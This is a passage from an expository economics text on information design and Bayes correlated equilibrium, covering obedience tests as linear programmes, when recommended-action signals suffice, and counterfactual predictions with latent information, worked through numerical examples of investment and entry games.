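The announcement is essential. Let A* be A with the names of its two signals swapped, so that "good" indicates the bad state. A* is as informative as A, because players who know they are in A* can reverse their response to each signal. But if a coin flip decides between A and A* and the players do not see the result, "good" and "bad" are equally likely in either state, so the players learn nothing from their signals and can no longer match the state more than half the time.

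### When there is a most informative member

With one player, the class is easy to describe in terms of beliefs. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) defines for each action the set of beliefs at which it is optimal. The outcome determines the player's average belief when she takes the action. A member of the class can spread her beliefs around this average in any way that keeps them in the set.

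If there are two states, a belief is a single number and each set is an interval. The widest spread with a given average puts all its weight on the two ends of the interval, and we can garble it into any other spread with that average. Doing this for every action produces a member that is more informative than all the others. In the one-player problem with a signal that is right three times in four, the player chooses a₁ when her belief in θ₁ is between 1/2 and 1. Her average belief when she chooses it is 3/4, so in the most informative member she is certain half the time and has learned nothing the other half. This is the one-player version of B, while A is the least informative member.

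With three states, the class of information structures that fit the observed play may have no most informative member. Suppose the three states are equally likely and a player can act or refrain. Refraining pays 0. Acting pays 0.9 in state 1 and −1 in the other two. The observer sees that she never acts. This fits a player who learns only whether the state is 3. If it is not, she thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so acting would pay 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 on average. It also fits a player who learns only whether the state is 2, for the same reason. A structure at least as informative as both would reveal the state. The player would then act in state 1, which the observer has never seen, so no structure in the class is at least as informative as both.

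The beliefs over three states fill a triangle, and the beliefs at which this player refrains form a region with four corners. A widest spread can use either pair of opposite corners, and neither of the resulting information structures is a garbling of the other. If every action's region were a triangle, the corners would again give a unique widest spread.

### The test as a linear programme

Obedience and the prior condition are linear in φ, so testing an outcome requires only arithmetic, and searching for one that meets the conditions is a linear programme. The unknowns are φ(a, θ), one for each pair of an action profile and a state, and each must be non-negative. Each state adds one prior equation, and together these equations ensure that the probabilities sum to 1. A player with k actions adds k(k − 1) obedience inequalities, one for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative.

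| Game | Unknowns | Prior equations | Obedience inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game (2 players, 2 actions, 2 states) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 players, 4 actions each, 5 states | 320 | 5 | 36 |
| 10 players, 2 actions each, 2 states | 2,048 | 2 | 20 |

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of players, but the number of incentive conditions does not. The programme is always finite, even though information structures can be arbitrarily complicated. Aumann noted the same advantage for correlated equilibria, which are computationally simpler than Nash equilibria because they form a polyhedron whose inequalities can be written down directly.

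If the observer knows the whole outcome, she only has to check whether it satisfies the inequalities. If she knows only the action distribution, she adds one equation for each action profile and checks whether any φ satisfies all the conditions. Suppose that in the investment game both players invest half the time and neither invests otherwise. Given these frequencies and the prior, the only unknown is q, the probability that play matches the state. Obedience holds exactly when q is at least 0.45, as shown above, so the observer can conclude only that q lies between 0.45 and 1. If she does not know the prior either, she can conclude that the players' belief that the state is good must be at least 0.45 when they invest and at most 0.55 when they do not. Since each case occurs half the time, the prior probability of the good state could be anything from 0.225 to 0.775.

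Doval and colleagues study this problem for a single decision maker. In their example, an analyst knows how often a judge grants bail but not how often the judge grants it to people who would go on to reoffend. For given payoffs, their main theorem provides finitely many inequalities, linear in the prior and in the frequencies of the decisions, that hold exactly when some information could explain the judge's decisions. They note that if the analyst allows any payoffs and any prior, some information can always explain the decisions, because a judge who is indifferent between the options could make any decisions. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* has a similar result for data on actions in games where players see one another's choices and do not wish to revise their own. The action distributions that pass its version of the obedience test are exactly those that could arise if the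 players had at least some known amount of information.

The programme can also show the range of possible behaviour before there are any data. Bergemann and Morris consider a firm that gains 0.55 by investing in a good state and loses 1 by investing in a bad one, where the two states are equally likely. The Bayes correlated equilibria form a triangle when the firm's probability of investing in the bad state is plotted against its probability of investing in the good state. The corners are never investing, as the firm does with no information; investing only in the good state, as it does with full information; and investing always in the good state and 55 per cent of the time in the bad one. A government that wants as much investment as possible would choose the last corner, where the firm is indifferent when it receives the recommendation to invest.

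An observer who also knows something about the players' information can reject more. If the firm has a signal of its own that is right nine times in ten, it must invest in the good state at least 0.9 − 0.1/0.55 of the time, or about 72 per cent, whatever else it learns. A signal that is right six times in ten adds no restriction, because the firm would never invest on that signal alone. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) restates the theorem for this case. The unknown is now a joint distribution of states, known signals and actions, and each player must be willing to follow her recommendation given both the recommendation and her known signal. If both players in the investment game are known to have a signal with two possible values, the programme grows from 8 unknowns to 32, and from 4 obedience inequalities to 8.

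Other restrictions on information can make the programme much larger. Milchtaich asks whether a mediator could produce a certain pattern of play in a game with two players, two types and two actions if a player's own type had no effect on the message that player received. The mediator could not, but showing this takes a programme with at least 256 unknowns, and Milchtaich needed a computer to check the result.

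## When is it safe to assume that players see only a recommended action?

Economists often say that a modeller may restrict attention to recommended actions "without loss of generality". The theorem behind this phrase shows that one outcome in one base game can be reproduced as one equilibrium of the direct information structure. That is enough for an observer who asks whether some information could have produced her data, because a single equilibrium shows that it could. It is also enough to compute the range of possible play with the linear programme of the previous section. A *designer*, such as a regulator who chooses what the players will learn, can rely on it too, as long as the players will coordinate on the equilibrium that the designer prefers.

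The direct structure may differ from the original in other respects. It may have fewer equilibria, as A has fewer than B, or more, and some of the new ones may be bad for the designer.

### A game with targets and roles

Whitmeyer gives an example with two players, each with two actions. Chance makes one of each player's actions her target, independently and with equal probabilities. Chance also makes one player the leader and the other the follower. The state consists of both targets and the roles. In the table, the designer's two main payoffs are 1 and 0.

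| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose their targets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the leader does | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Only the follower does | −1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Neither does | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The designer earns 1 only if both players choose their targets in every state. A direct structure gives each player only two possible signals. Both are needed to tell her which action is her target, so they can't also tell her anything about her role. She therefore thinks she is equally likely to be leader or follower and averages the two payoffs, which gives her an expected payoff of 0 if both players choose their targets or neither does, and −1 if exactly one does.

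With these average payoffs, each player wants to match the other. It is an equilibrium for both to obey, and also for both to do the opposite, since a player who alone switched back to her target would lose 1. In other equilibria, each player obeys half the time, and the designer earns 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0. The designer therefore earns either 1 or 0, depending on which equilibrium the players choose.

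Suppose the designer also announces who the leader is. The leader now strictly prefers her target, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so she compares a payoff of 0 from her own target with −1 from the other action. Both choose their targets in the only equilibrium, and the designer earns 1 for certain.

In the good equilibrium, both players always choose their targets with or without the announcement, so an observer cannot tell whether they know their roles. The two structures are therefore observationally equivalent in this game, but an outcome where both players do the opposite is possible only without the announcement.

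### Judging a device by its best equilibrium

Each information structure gives the designer a set of possible equilibrium payoffs. Whitmeyer supposes that the designer reduces this set to one number that lies between the worst and best payoffs and varies continuously with the set, such as the best payoff, the worst, or their average. In games with an uncertain state, obedient recommendations are always as good for the designer as any other signals if and only if this number is the best payoff.

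The standard argument proves the "if" half. For the "only if" half, take any rule that does not always pick the best payoff. Such a rule values some finite set of payoffs below its maximum. Whitmeyer extends the game above to any number of targets, arranged in a circle, so that recommending the targets produces exactly this set of equilibrium payoffs, while announcing the roles as well leaves only the maximum. A designer who uses the rule therefore prefers to announce the roles. In the two-target game, a designer who averages the best and worst payoffs values the recommendations at 1/2 and the richer signals at 1. Adjusting the recommendations slightly doesn't help, because any direct structure with an equilibrium payoff close to 1 also has one close to 0.

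The theorem is about all games taken together, so a cautious designer may still lose nothing in a particular game. For example, A has a single equilibrium, so its best and worst payoffs are the same.

A similar problem arises in mechanism design, where a designer sets the rules by which people's reports lead to decisions. The *revelation principle* lets the designer consider only mechanisms in which people report their private information truthfully, but Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, notes that it also preserves just one equilibrium. The principle holds for every game only if the designer judges a mechanism by its best equilibrium, though this criterion hardly matters when payments are allowed.

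### When the players know the state

If there is only one possible state, however, signals can only coordinate the players, and a designer who considers only the worst equilibrium can safely use obedient recommendations. Players can always ignore their signals and play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so no device can guarantee the designer more than the worst Nash equilibrium gives. Recommendations drawn independently from that equilibrium guarantee the same amount. This argument fails when the state is uncertain, because information can make players unwilling to act as if they had none. For example, a leader who knows her role will not go back to matching the follower.

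A designer who gives weight to both the best and the worst equilibrium can still do worse by using recommendations. Whitmeyer builds on an example by Indrajit Ray, in which two players each choose X or Y. Each earns 4/3 if both choose X and 5 if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X earns 7 and the other earns 2. A player prefers X if she thinks the probability that the other will choose X is below 3/4, and Y if she thinks it is above 3/4.

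Suppose a mediator recommends X to both players with probability 1/8, and X to one and Y to the other with probability 7/16 each way. Obeying is an equilibrium. A player who hears X believes the other heard X with probability 2/9, so she chooses X. One who hears Y knows the other heard X, so she chooses Y. Doing the opposite of the recommendation is also an equilibrium. A player who hears X then expects the other to choose X with probability 7/9, just above the 3/4 threshold for choosing Y, so she chooses Y. One who hears Y expects the other to choose Y, so she chooses X. In this second equilibrium, both players choose Y with probability 1/8, which never happens when they obey.

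Now suppose that in 16 of the 49 cases where the mediator would have recommended Y to player 1 and X to player 2, both players get a separate signal instead. They can still play Y and X after this signal, so the original distribution of actions remains possible. But when player 2 hears X, she now assigns probability 33/47, about 0.70, to player 1 having heard Y. If player 1 did the opposite of her recommendation, player 1 would choose X with that probability. Because it is below 3/4, player 2 would choose X rather than disobey, and the disobedient equilibrium disappears.

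In any equilibrium under the richer device, the probability that both players choose Y is at most 1/16. No device can guarantee less, because the base game has a Nash equilibrium in which each chooses Y with probability 1/4. A designer who cares only about the worst equilibrium could therefore do equally well by always recommending X to one player and Y to the other. Whitmeyer obtains a game in which some designers strictly prefer the richer device by adding a third player, whose responses give the designer the highest payoff only under the mediator's original distribution.

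Whitmeyer also describes every rule for which recommendations suffice, assuming that raising the designer's payoffs never lowers the value of a device. The value must be the larger of the worst payoff and some increasing function of the best payoff. For example, a designer could use the best payoff minus a fixed amount, or the worst payoff if that is higher. The average of the best and worst payoffs does not have this form.

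### When the designer expects the worst

In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva study the designer's problem through the players' beliefs about the state and about one another's beliefs. Their approach allows different rules for selecting equilibria. They apply it to an investment game in which the players settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) solve the problem for a general class of games in which each player chooses between a high and a low action and is more willing to choose the high one when more of the others do.

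In their main example, investing costs player 1 7 and player 2 8. An investor gains 3 if the other player also invests, and 9 if the state is good, which it is half the time. The designer wants as many investors as possible. If the designer can choose the equilibrium, the best plan is to recommend that player 1 always invest, and that player 2 invest in every good state and four-fifths of the bad ones. When player 2 hears "invest", the state is good with probability 5/9, so her expected payoff from investing is 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 5 = 0, and she is just willing to obey. On average, 1.9 players invest. But nobody investing is also an equilibrium under this plan, so a designer who expects the worst equilibrium expects no investors.

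Private signals can guarantee almost 1.5 investors. The designer publicly announces slightly more than half of the bad states and wants both players to invest in all other states. The designer draws a whole number m ≥ 0, with each value only slightly less likely than the one before, puts the players in a random order, and sends the signal m + 1 to the first and m + 2 to the second. A player whose signal is 5 knows that the other player's signal is 4 or 6, but not which.

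In a small share of the good states, both players instead receive the signal 1. The designer makes this much more likely than any other way of receiving a 1, so a player who does is almost sure that the state is good and invests whatever the other does. Next, suppose that players with signals up to 4 invest, and consider player 1 with the signal 5. At worst, the other player invests only if her signal is 4, in which case player 1 is second in the order. The probabilities and payoffs for player 1 are approximately:

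| | Probability | Payoff from investing |
|---|---|---|
| First in the order, good state | 1/3 | 2 |
| First in the order, bad state | 1/6 | −7 |
| Second in the order, good state | 1/6 | 5 |
| Second in the order, bad state | 1/12 | −4 |

The products of the two columns add up to zero. Since the designer leaves out slightly more than half of the bad states, the true sum is a little above zero, and player 1 invests. The same calculation works for player 2 and for every signal in turn, so in the only equilibrium, everyone who receives a number invests. Both players invest in every good state and nearly half of the bad ones, so almost 1.5 players invest on average. Morris and colleagues show that public signals cannot guarantee anything close to this.

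When players settle on the equilibrium in which they take the high action least, outcomes generally have to satisfy a stronger condition than obedience, called *sequential obedience*. The designer recommends the high action to players one by one, in a random order that may depend on the state. Each player must be willing to take it while expecting only those before her to do so. If in some state everyone would take the high action regardless of the others, the outcomes that the designer can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, are exactly those that satisfy both kinds of obedience and respect the prior.

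A linear programme can still find the best such outcome, but its unknowns are now the probabilities of ordered lists of players. For each state, there are 16 lists and 8 action profiles with three players, rising to almost 10 million lists and 1,024 action profiles with ten. A modeller can still test outcomes without working out the numbered signals, but the players need those signals for the outcome to be their only equilibrium.

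The players in this example can predict each other's actions but not each other's signals. *Adversarial coordination and information design* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the best public policy against events such as bank runs. Each investor can predict what the others will do but cannot tell whether they invest because they know the bank is sound or because they trust one another to stay.

Even with a single decision maker, sending only recommended actions can reduce the payoff a designer can guarantee. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a person who may choose any action that is nearly as good as the best one. In one family of problems with three states and two actions, every scheme that only recommends actions guarantees the designer at most half of what other signals could.

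### Limits on what players can know

The direct structure for an outcome is a legitimate explanation of the data only if the players could have had that information. For example, a modeller may want to exclude information structures in which some firm knows next year's demand precisely, because she thinks no firm could have known it. A natural test checks whether the outcome satisfies obedience and whether players with admissible information could have produced it by some strategies, optimal or not. Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024), in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, show that this test can accept outcomes that no admissible information structure explains, and establish exactly when the test is correct.

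In their example, each of two players sees a signal of 0 or 1. The state is 0 if the signals are equal and 1 if they differ. All four combinations of signals are equally likely, so neither player learns anything about the state from her own signal. Each player earns 1 if their actions match in state 0 or differ in state 1, so playing their signals is an equilibrium. Now suppose that player 2 still plays her signal, while player 1 plays 1 whenever her signal is 1 and a quarter of the time when it is 0. They then earn 1 with probability 7/8. This outcome satisfies obedience, because a player who knows only her action has no reason to change it.

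But these strategies are not an equilibrium. When player 1 sees a 0, she knows that playing 0 will succeed and playing 1 will fail, so she would stop making the mistake. No other strategies generate this outcome from these signals. If the modeller is sure that the players have exactly this information, the test accepts an outcome that cannot arise in equilibrium.

The error comes from letting player 1 throw away information that she would want to use. Brooks and colleagues call a structure an *individual garbling* of another if the players can produce it by separately garbling their own signals. The garbling is *coordinated* if each player, once she knows her garbled signal, learns nothing more about the state or the others' garbled signals from her original signal, and so has no reason to use it. A set of information structures is *individual garbling complete* if every individual garbling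 of a member is also a coordinated individual garbling of some member, possibly a different one. The test is exact in every game if and only if the set of admissible structures has this property.

The modeller can easily ensure completeness by admitting every individual garbling of every admissible structure, on the grounds that players who could know something could also know less. In the example, this adds a structure in which player 1 sees only the noisy version of her signal, and the outcome becomes an equilibrium.

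The restriction may still exclude many outcomes. In the investment game, suppose the players can learn at most the state and share no source of noise, so that C and its individual garblings are the only admissible structures. The test then rejects A's outcome, in which the players always make the same mistakes, but accepts one in which each player is right three times in four and they err independently. A known minimum of information, such as the bidders' or firms' own signals in the previous section, tightens the obedience conditions. Specifying the complete set of admissible structures instead limits which outcomes are feasible, without changing those conditions.

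Brooks and colleagues also propose a limit that is easy to compute, based on how far actions and states are from being independent:

Σ |φ(a, θ) − φ(a) μ(θ)| ≤ ε, summed over a and θ,

where φ(a) is the action distribution. The sum is 0 if actions carry no information about the state and, with two equally likely states, 1 if they reveal it. Garbling never increases the sum, which is why the corresponding set of structures is complete.

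They apply the limit to a game in which two players each decide whether to attack. The good and bad states are equally likely, and if both players attack, each earns 1/4 in the good state and loses 7/4 in the bad one. Without a limit, the highest possible probability of a joint attack is 4/7. The players then always attack in the good state and attack one time in seven in the bad state, which makes the sum 6/7. For any limit ε below 6/7, the highest probability is 2ε/3, so halving the limit from 6/7 to 3/7 halves the highest probability of a joint attack.

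### Players who choose what to learn

As noted earlier, players who pay for their information and use it in only one game have no reason to buy more than one signal per action. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, ask which outcomes can arise when players may choose any signal up to some level of detail and more informative signals always cost more. They find that obedience is necessary but not quite sufficient. It must also be true that if two of a player's actions come with different beliefs about the state and the others' actions, no single action is optimal under both beliefs. Otherwise she could take that action in both cases and save the cost of telling them apart.

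For the common recommendations of the previous section, which players follow if the probability q of matching the state is at least 0.45, this extra condition excludes only the case q = 0.45. In that case players gain nothing by obeying, so they would not pay for the recommendation. At any higher q, obeying is strictly better, and players would buy the recommendation if its cost were low enough.

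Denti and Ravid prove that the same holds for almost all payoffs: any outcome that satisfies obedience is the limit of outcomes that also satisfy the extra condition. An observer then can't tell from play whether players acquired their information or already had it. This is harder to prove with several players than with one, because a slight change in payoffs doesn't always remove indifference. In matching pennies, for instance, both players are indifferent in the only equilibrium, and remain so in all games with similar payoffs. The result may not cover auctions and oligopolies, because "almost all payoffs" can leave out their special payoff structures.

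The players' welfare can differ even where their play is the same. In A's outcome each player earns 0.3 before any costs. If one player bought no information while the other played as before, she could expect 0 whatever she did. By Denti and Ravid's theorem, a player who buys information could therefore have any payoff after costs from 0 up to, but not including, 0.3. If the players already have A's signal, a government that publishes it changes nothing, but if they each pay for it, publication could save each of them up to 0.3.

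Players may also prefer to know less. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) considers players who can publicly commit not to look at their signals. In Aumann's game of chicken, for example, the mediator's recommendations give each player 5 on average. A player who visibly refused to hear hers could hope that the other would play cautiously, so that she would get 7 by playing boldly. A designer who overlooks this possibility may get very different play from what she intended, even if she aims to maximise the players' own payoffs. Besides obedience, her design must then satisfy conditions that make each player willing to look.

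### Games with several stages

When players act more than once, the timing of recommendations matters. Suppose a firm first decides whether to explore a site, at a cost of 0.3, and can drill only if it has explored. Drilling pays 1 if there is oil and −1 if there is none, and both are equally likely. If exploring reveals whether there is oil, the firm always explores and drills only if there is oil, for an average payoff of 1/2 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2.

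Now suppose the firm receives its whole plan at the start. From the plan "explore, then do not drill", it infers that there is no oil, so it refuses to explore. An analyst who treated each plan as a single action and applied the ordinary obedience test would therefore reject behaviour that a sensible firm could produce. In the right test, the firm receives a separate recommendation for each decision, and only when it reaches that decision.

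Decisions that are never reached cause another difficulty. A newcomer may stay out of a market because it expects the existing firm would respond by cutting prices. Since the existing firm never has to respond, its response has probability zero in the outcome, and its obedience condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which always holds. An analyst who doubts that firms carry out threats against their own interest must also check whether any information could have made the price cut worthwhile.

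Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to games in which players receive information and act over several stages. Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, also let the order of moves vary, since their analyst knows the payoffs but not who moved when. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (2021) gives an obedience principle for games whose state changes from period to period, under which a designer can achieve with recommendations any goal she can achieve with other signals. Like the original theorem, the principle concerns one equilibrium.

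Releasing information over time can also help a designer rule out unwanted equilibria. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies this in coordination games with two actions. The designer says nothing while players choose the preferred action, and releases partial public information if they begin to doubt it. This makes the designer's best possible equilibrium the only one. In the example of Morris and colleagues, where players act once, ruling out unwanted equilibria lowers the average number of investors from 1.9 to 1.5.

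The signals that a modeller should give the players depend on the purpose of the model:

| Purpose | Signals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Test whether some information could explain an outcome in one game | One recommended action per player |
| Find the designer's best outcome if the players choose her preferred equilibrium | One recommended action per player |
| Guarantee an outcome in every equilibrium, with one possible state | Recommendations from a Nash equilibrium, for a designer who looks only at the worst case |
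| Guarantee an outcome in every equilibrium, with an uncertain state | Often more than recommendations, such as roles or numbered private signals |
| Test an outcome when there are limits on what players can know | One recommended action per player, if the admissible structures are individual garbling complete |
| Describe play when players buy information | One recommended action per player, with costs added to assess welfare |
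| Describe play over several stages | A recommendation at each decision, including those never reached |
| Predict play in another game from the same information | A recommendation for each game |

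## What can be predicted when the payoffs change?

An analyst who knows the payoffs of the investment game, but has data only from before the charge, can't tell whether players will keep investing half the time, as in A, or cut back to a quarter, as in B. But she can find every outcome that could follow under some information structure that fits her data, and so put bounds on whatever she wants to predict. Bergemann and colleagues showed in 2022 that she can do this with a linear programme. They call the game that generated the data the *observed game* and the one with changed payoffs the *counterfactual game*.

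### A new cut-off among old beliefs

Their first example is a simple version of a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy, in which workers choose between occupations. A worker can opt in to a job or stay out. Staying out pays 0, and opting in pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. The analyst observes this outcome:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Opts in | 1/8 | 3/8 |

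A worker opts in if the probability p she assigns to the good state is at least 1/2. As before, the table determines only the average of p, which is 1/4 when she stays out and 3/4 when she opts in, but not how p varies around those averages.

If opting in pays 0.25 more in both states, so that it pays 1.25 or −0.75, its expected payoff is 2p − 0.75 and the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Anyone who opted in before still does. Someone who stayed out switches if her belief lies between the two cut-offs, but the table doesn't show how often that happens. She never switches if her belief was always 1/4 when she stayed out, but she switches half of those times if her belief was 0 in half of them and 1/2 in the other half.

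Two observationally equivalent information structures can imply different behavior after payoffs change if beliefs that used to lead to the same action now lead to different ones. With several players, these can include beliefs about one another's actions.

### The linked game

Suppose the worker made both decisions at the same moment, one at the old payoffs and one at the new, with the same information, and received the sum of the two payoffs. The analyst happens to see only the first decision. In the *linked game*, every player does this. Player i chooses a pair (aᵢ, âᵢ), where aᵢ is her action in the observed game and âᵢ her action in the counterfactual game, and her payoff is

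uᵢ(a, θ) + ûᵢ(â, θ).

The two games affect each other only through the players' information. An outcome of the linked game is a joint distribution ψ(a, â, θ). Summing ψ over â gives an outcome of the observed game, and summing ψ over a gives an outcome of the counterfactual game.

Let φ be the observed outcome. Bergemann and colleagues call an outcome φ̂ of the counterfactual game a counterfactual prediction if a single information structure has an equilibrium that generates φ in the observed game and an equilibrium that generates φ̂ in the counterfactual game. They prove that φ̂ is a counterfactual prediction if and only if the linked game has a Bayes correlated equilibrium whose marginals are φ in the observed game and φ̂ in the counterfactual game. This follows from a more general theorem that a list of outcomes, one for each of any number of games, can arise from a common information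 structure if and only if the game linking them all has a Bayes correlated equilibrium with those outcomes as its marginals.

The proof relies on the payoffs being additive. For any information structure and strategies in the linked game, a player's expected payoff is the sum of her expected payoffs in the two games, and each of these depends only on how people behave in that game. She can therefore gain by deviating in the linked game if and only if she can gain by deviating in at least one of the two games taken alone. So a strategy profile is an equilibrium of the linked game exactly when its two parts are equilibria of their own games.

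Suppose some information structure has equilibria generating φ in the observed game and φ̂ in the counterfactual game. If the players follow both strategies at once, they are in equilibrium in the linked game. By Bergemann and Morris's theorem for a single game, the outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and its marginals are φ and φ̂. Conversely, let ψ be a Bayes correlated equilibrium of the linked game with those marginals. In the direct structure for ψ, each player receives a recommended pair (aᵢ, âᵢ), and obeying is an equilibrium. Obeying aᵢ is therefore an equilibrium of the observed game, and obeying âᵢ is an equilibrium of the counterfactual game, under the same information structure.

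### From infinitely many unknowns to finitely many

To predict play in one counterfactual game, the analyst needs only finitely many signals for each player, even though an information structure may have infinitely many and, with several players, has to account for what each believes about the others' beliefs. If two signals lead a player to the same action in the observed game and to the same action in the counterfactual game, merging them changes neither outcome and leaves her willing to act as before. A player with k actions in one game and m in the other therefore never needs more than km signals.

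The unknowns are the numbers ψ(a, â, θ). For every player i, every recommended pair (aᵢ, âᵢ) and every alternative bᵢ, they must satisfy

Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ψ(a, â, θ) ≥ 0,

Σ [ûᵢ(âᵢ, â₋ᵢ, θ) − ûᵢ(bᵢ, â₋ᵢ, θ)] ψ(a, â, θ) ≥ 0,

where both sums run over a₋ᵢ, â₋ᵢ and θ. Since the payoffs add up, there is no need to check deviations in both games at once. But the player knows both halves of her recommendation when she considers either deviation, and this is how the conditions express that her information is the same in the two games. The data add the equations

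Σ ψ(a, â, θ) = φ(a, θ), summed over â.

The worker's problem has 8 unknowns, 4 data equations and 8 inequalities. Linking the investment game to the same game with a charge gives 32 unknowns, 8 data equations and 16 inequalities. If the analyst sees only actions, or only some statistic such as the winning bid in an auction, she has fewer or weaker equations, but they are still linear. She can find the lowest and highest possible values of any average, such as average profit or the average number of investors, by solving two linear programmes. Every value in between is also possible, because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

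However, the merged signals suit only one pair of games. Two signals that can be merged when studying one tax change may have to be kept separate for another, so each new question requires its own programme.

The model can accommodate data in which people have different sources of information or play different equilibria, as Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2021) explain in *Online Appendix to Counterfactuals with Latent Information*. If firms in different towns have different sources, or have settled on different equilibria, the analyst can treat the name of the town as a public signal in one larger structure. The same theory also covers a change in the prior, provided that the signals keep their probabilities in each state and no state becomes possible that was impossible before. Raising the probability of the good state from 1/2 to 5/8 has the same effect on the worker as multiplying her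 payoffs by 1.25 in the good state and by 0.75 in the bad one. This gives the payoffs of 1.25 and −0.75 above, so the bounds that follow apply to either change.

### Bounds for the worker

The worker's programme can be solved by hand. She still opts in whenever she did before, which contributes 3/8 × 1.25 − 1/8 × 0.75 = 0.375 to her expected payoff. Let x be the probability that the state is good and she switches from staying out to opting in, and y the probability that the state is bad and she switches. Switching contributes 1.25x − 0.75y, which can't be negative because then she would not switch, so she earns at least 0.375. She used to stay out in these cases, so the good state must have been no more likely than the bad one, which means x ≤ y. In the data, the probability that the state is good and she stays out is 1/8, so x ≤ 1/8. Switching therefore contributes at most 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625,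 and her expected payoff lies between 0.375 and 0.4375.

The one-player versions of A and B attain these bounds. With A's signal, she never switches and earns 0.375. With B's, she opts in unless she knows the state is bad, and earns 1/4 × 1.25 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.4375. A's signal is the least informative in the class and B's is the most informative, so by Blackwell's theorem they also give her the lowest and highest expected payoffs after any other change in the game's payoffs.

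The lower bound has a general formula for one player:

Σ max Σ φ(a, θ) û(â, θ),

where the inner sum runs over θ, the maximum is over â, and the outer sum runs over a. The player looks up her old action and does as well as she can with that knowledge. With three or more states, the lower bound still comes from the direct structure, but the upper bound may come from different structures for different counterfactuals. In the earlier example with three states, the player who never acts might know whether the state is 3 or whether it is 2, but not both. If she could later bet on whether the state is 3, the first structure would give her the highest payoff, and if she could bet on whether it is 2, the second would.

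If the payoffs do not change, a single player's welfare can be predicted exactly, because with the same information and options, all her optimal strategies earn the same amount. Her behaviour is harder to predict. For example, a worker who knows nothing half the time is indifferent in those cases, so she might opt in anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4 of the time.

At the new payoffs, the probability of opting in is lowest, at 1/2, if she never switches from staying out to opting in. It is highest if as many of her beliefs as possible reach the new cut-off of 0.375. Her beliefs when she stayed out averaged 1/4, so at most two-thirds of them can have been 0.375, with the rest at 0. She then opts in 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 of the time. Because she is indifferent whenever she switches, this information structure also gives her the lowest payoff, 0.375.

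| After opting in gains 0.25 | Information held fixed | Information free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Probability of opting in | 1/2 to 5/6 | 1/5 to 1 |

In the last column, the analyst assumes only that the two states are still equally likely. A worker with no information would always opt in and earn 0.25, and one with full information would earn 1.25/2 = 0.625. A worker opts in least often if a fifth of the time she learns that the state is good, and otherwise she believes it is good with probability 0.375, at which she is willing to stay out.

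If the analyst saw potential earnings only for workers who take the job, the bounds on the payoff would widen from 0.375–0.4375 to 0.375–0.5. The payoff reaches the new upper bound if the worker had a belief of 1/2 every time she stayed out. If taking the job became less valuable instead, the missing data would make no difference, because workers who stayed out before would still stay out and earn 0 whatever the state.

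### Two firms and a coin they ignored

The second example is the entry game from earlier. Each firm's entry cost is 0 or 2. Before costs, a firm earns 3 if it enters alone and 1 if both firms enter. The analyst observes that each firm enters exactly when its cost is low. Producer surplus, the sum of the firms' expected profits, is 2.

This outcome limits what firms can know. Each firm enters exactly when its cost is low, so it must know its own cost. A low-cost firm profits from entering whatever its rival does, so it may know anything about the rival's cost. But a high-cost firm with no information about its rival expects a profit of (3 + 1)/2 − 2 = 0 from entering, so it is indifferent. Any informative signal about the rival's cost would sometimes make a high-cost rival seem more likely, and the firm would then enter. The analyst never sees a high-cost firm enter, so high-cost firms must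 know nothing about their rivals' costs.

This does not rule out the game's other equilibrium, in which a high-cost firm also enters if a shared coin picks it. A low-cost firm then faces a rival three-quarters of the time instead of half, and its expected profit falls from 2 to 1.5. High-cost firms still make nothing, so producer surplus falls to 1.5, although neither the payoffs nor the information have changed. The firms ignored the coin in the observed equilibrium, so the data cannot show whether there was one. By the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues, the prediction for the unchanged game is therefore any surplus from 1.5 to 2.

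Given her information, a single player earns the same payoff from every optimal strategy. When there are several players, such as competing firms, each firm's highest attainable payoff depends on what its rival does, and the same information structure may support several equilibria with different profits. Under the theorem, firms may change equilibrium whether or not the payoffs change.

If each firm gains an extra 0.25 from entering, the analyst can conclude only that surplus lies between about 1.68 and 2.1. At the lower end, a shared random device selects high-cost firms to enter so often that they gain nothing on average from doing so. At the upper end, the device never selects both firms and selects each with probability 1/5. A subsidy to entry might therefore reduce the firms' combined profits, even counting the subsidy. If firms instead lose a positive amount z below 1 by entering,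 the prediction is unique, with a surplus of 2 − z, because high-cost firms, who know nothing about their rivals' costs, strictly prefer to stay out whatever the device selects.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are more like decisions by one player. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so predicted payoffs are unique if nothing changes. In the example of Bergemann and colleagues, the first player earns 0 in the data and must earn 0 again if the information stays the same. If the information can change, she could earn anything from −1/2, when only her opponent knows the state, to 1/2, when only she does.

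### Payoffs that vary in the data

An analyst can learn much more about beliefs if payoffs already vary in her data. A *payoff shifter*, such as the cost of travelling to work, is something that affects a player's payoff and that both the player and the analyst can see.

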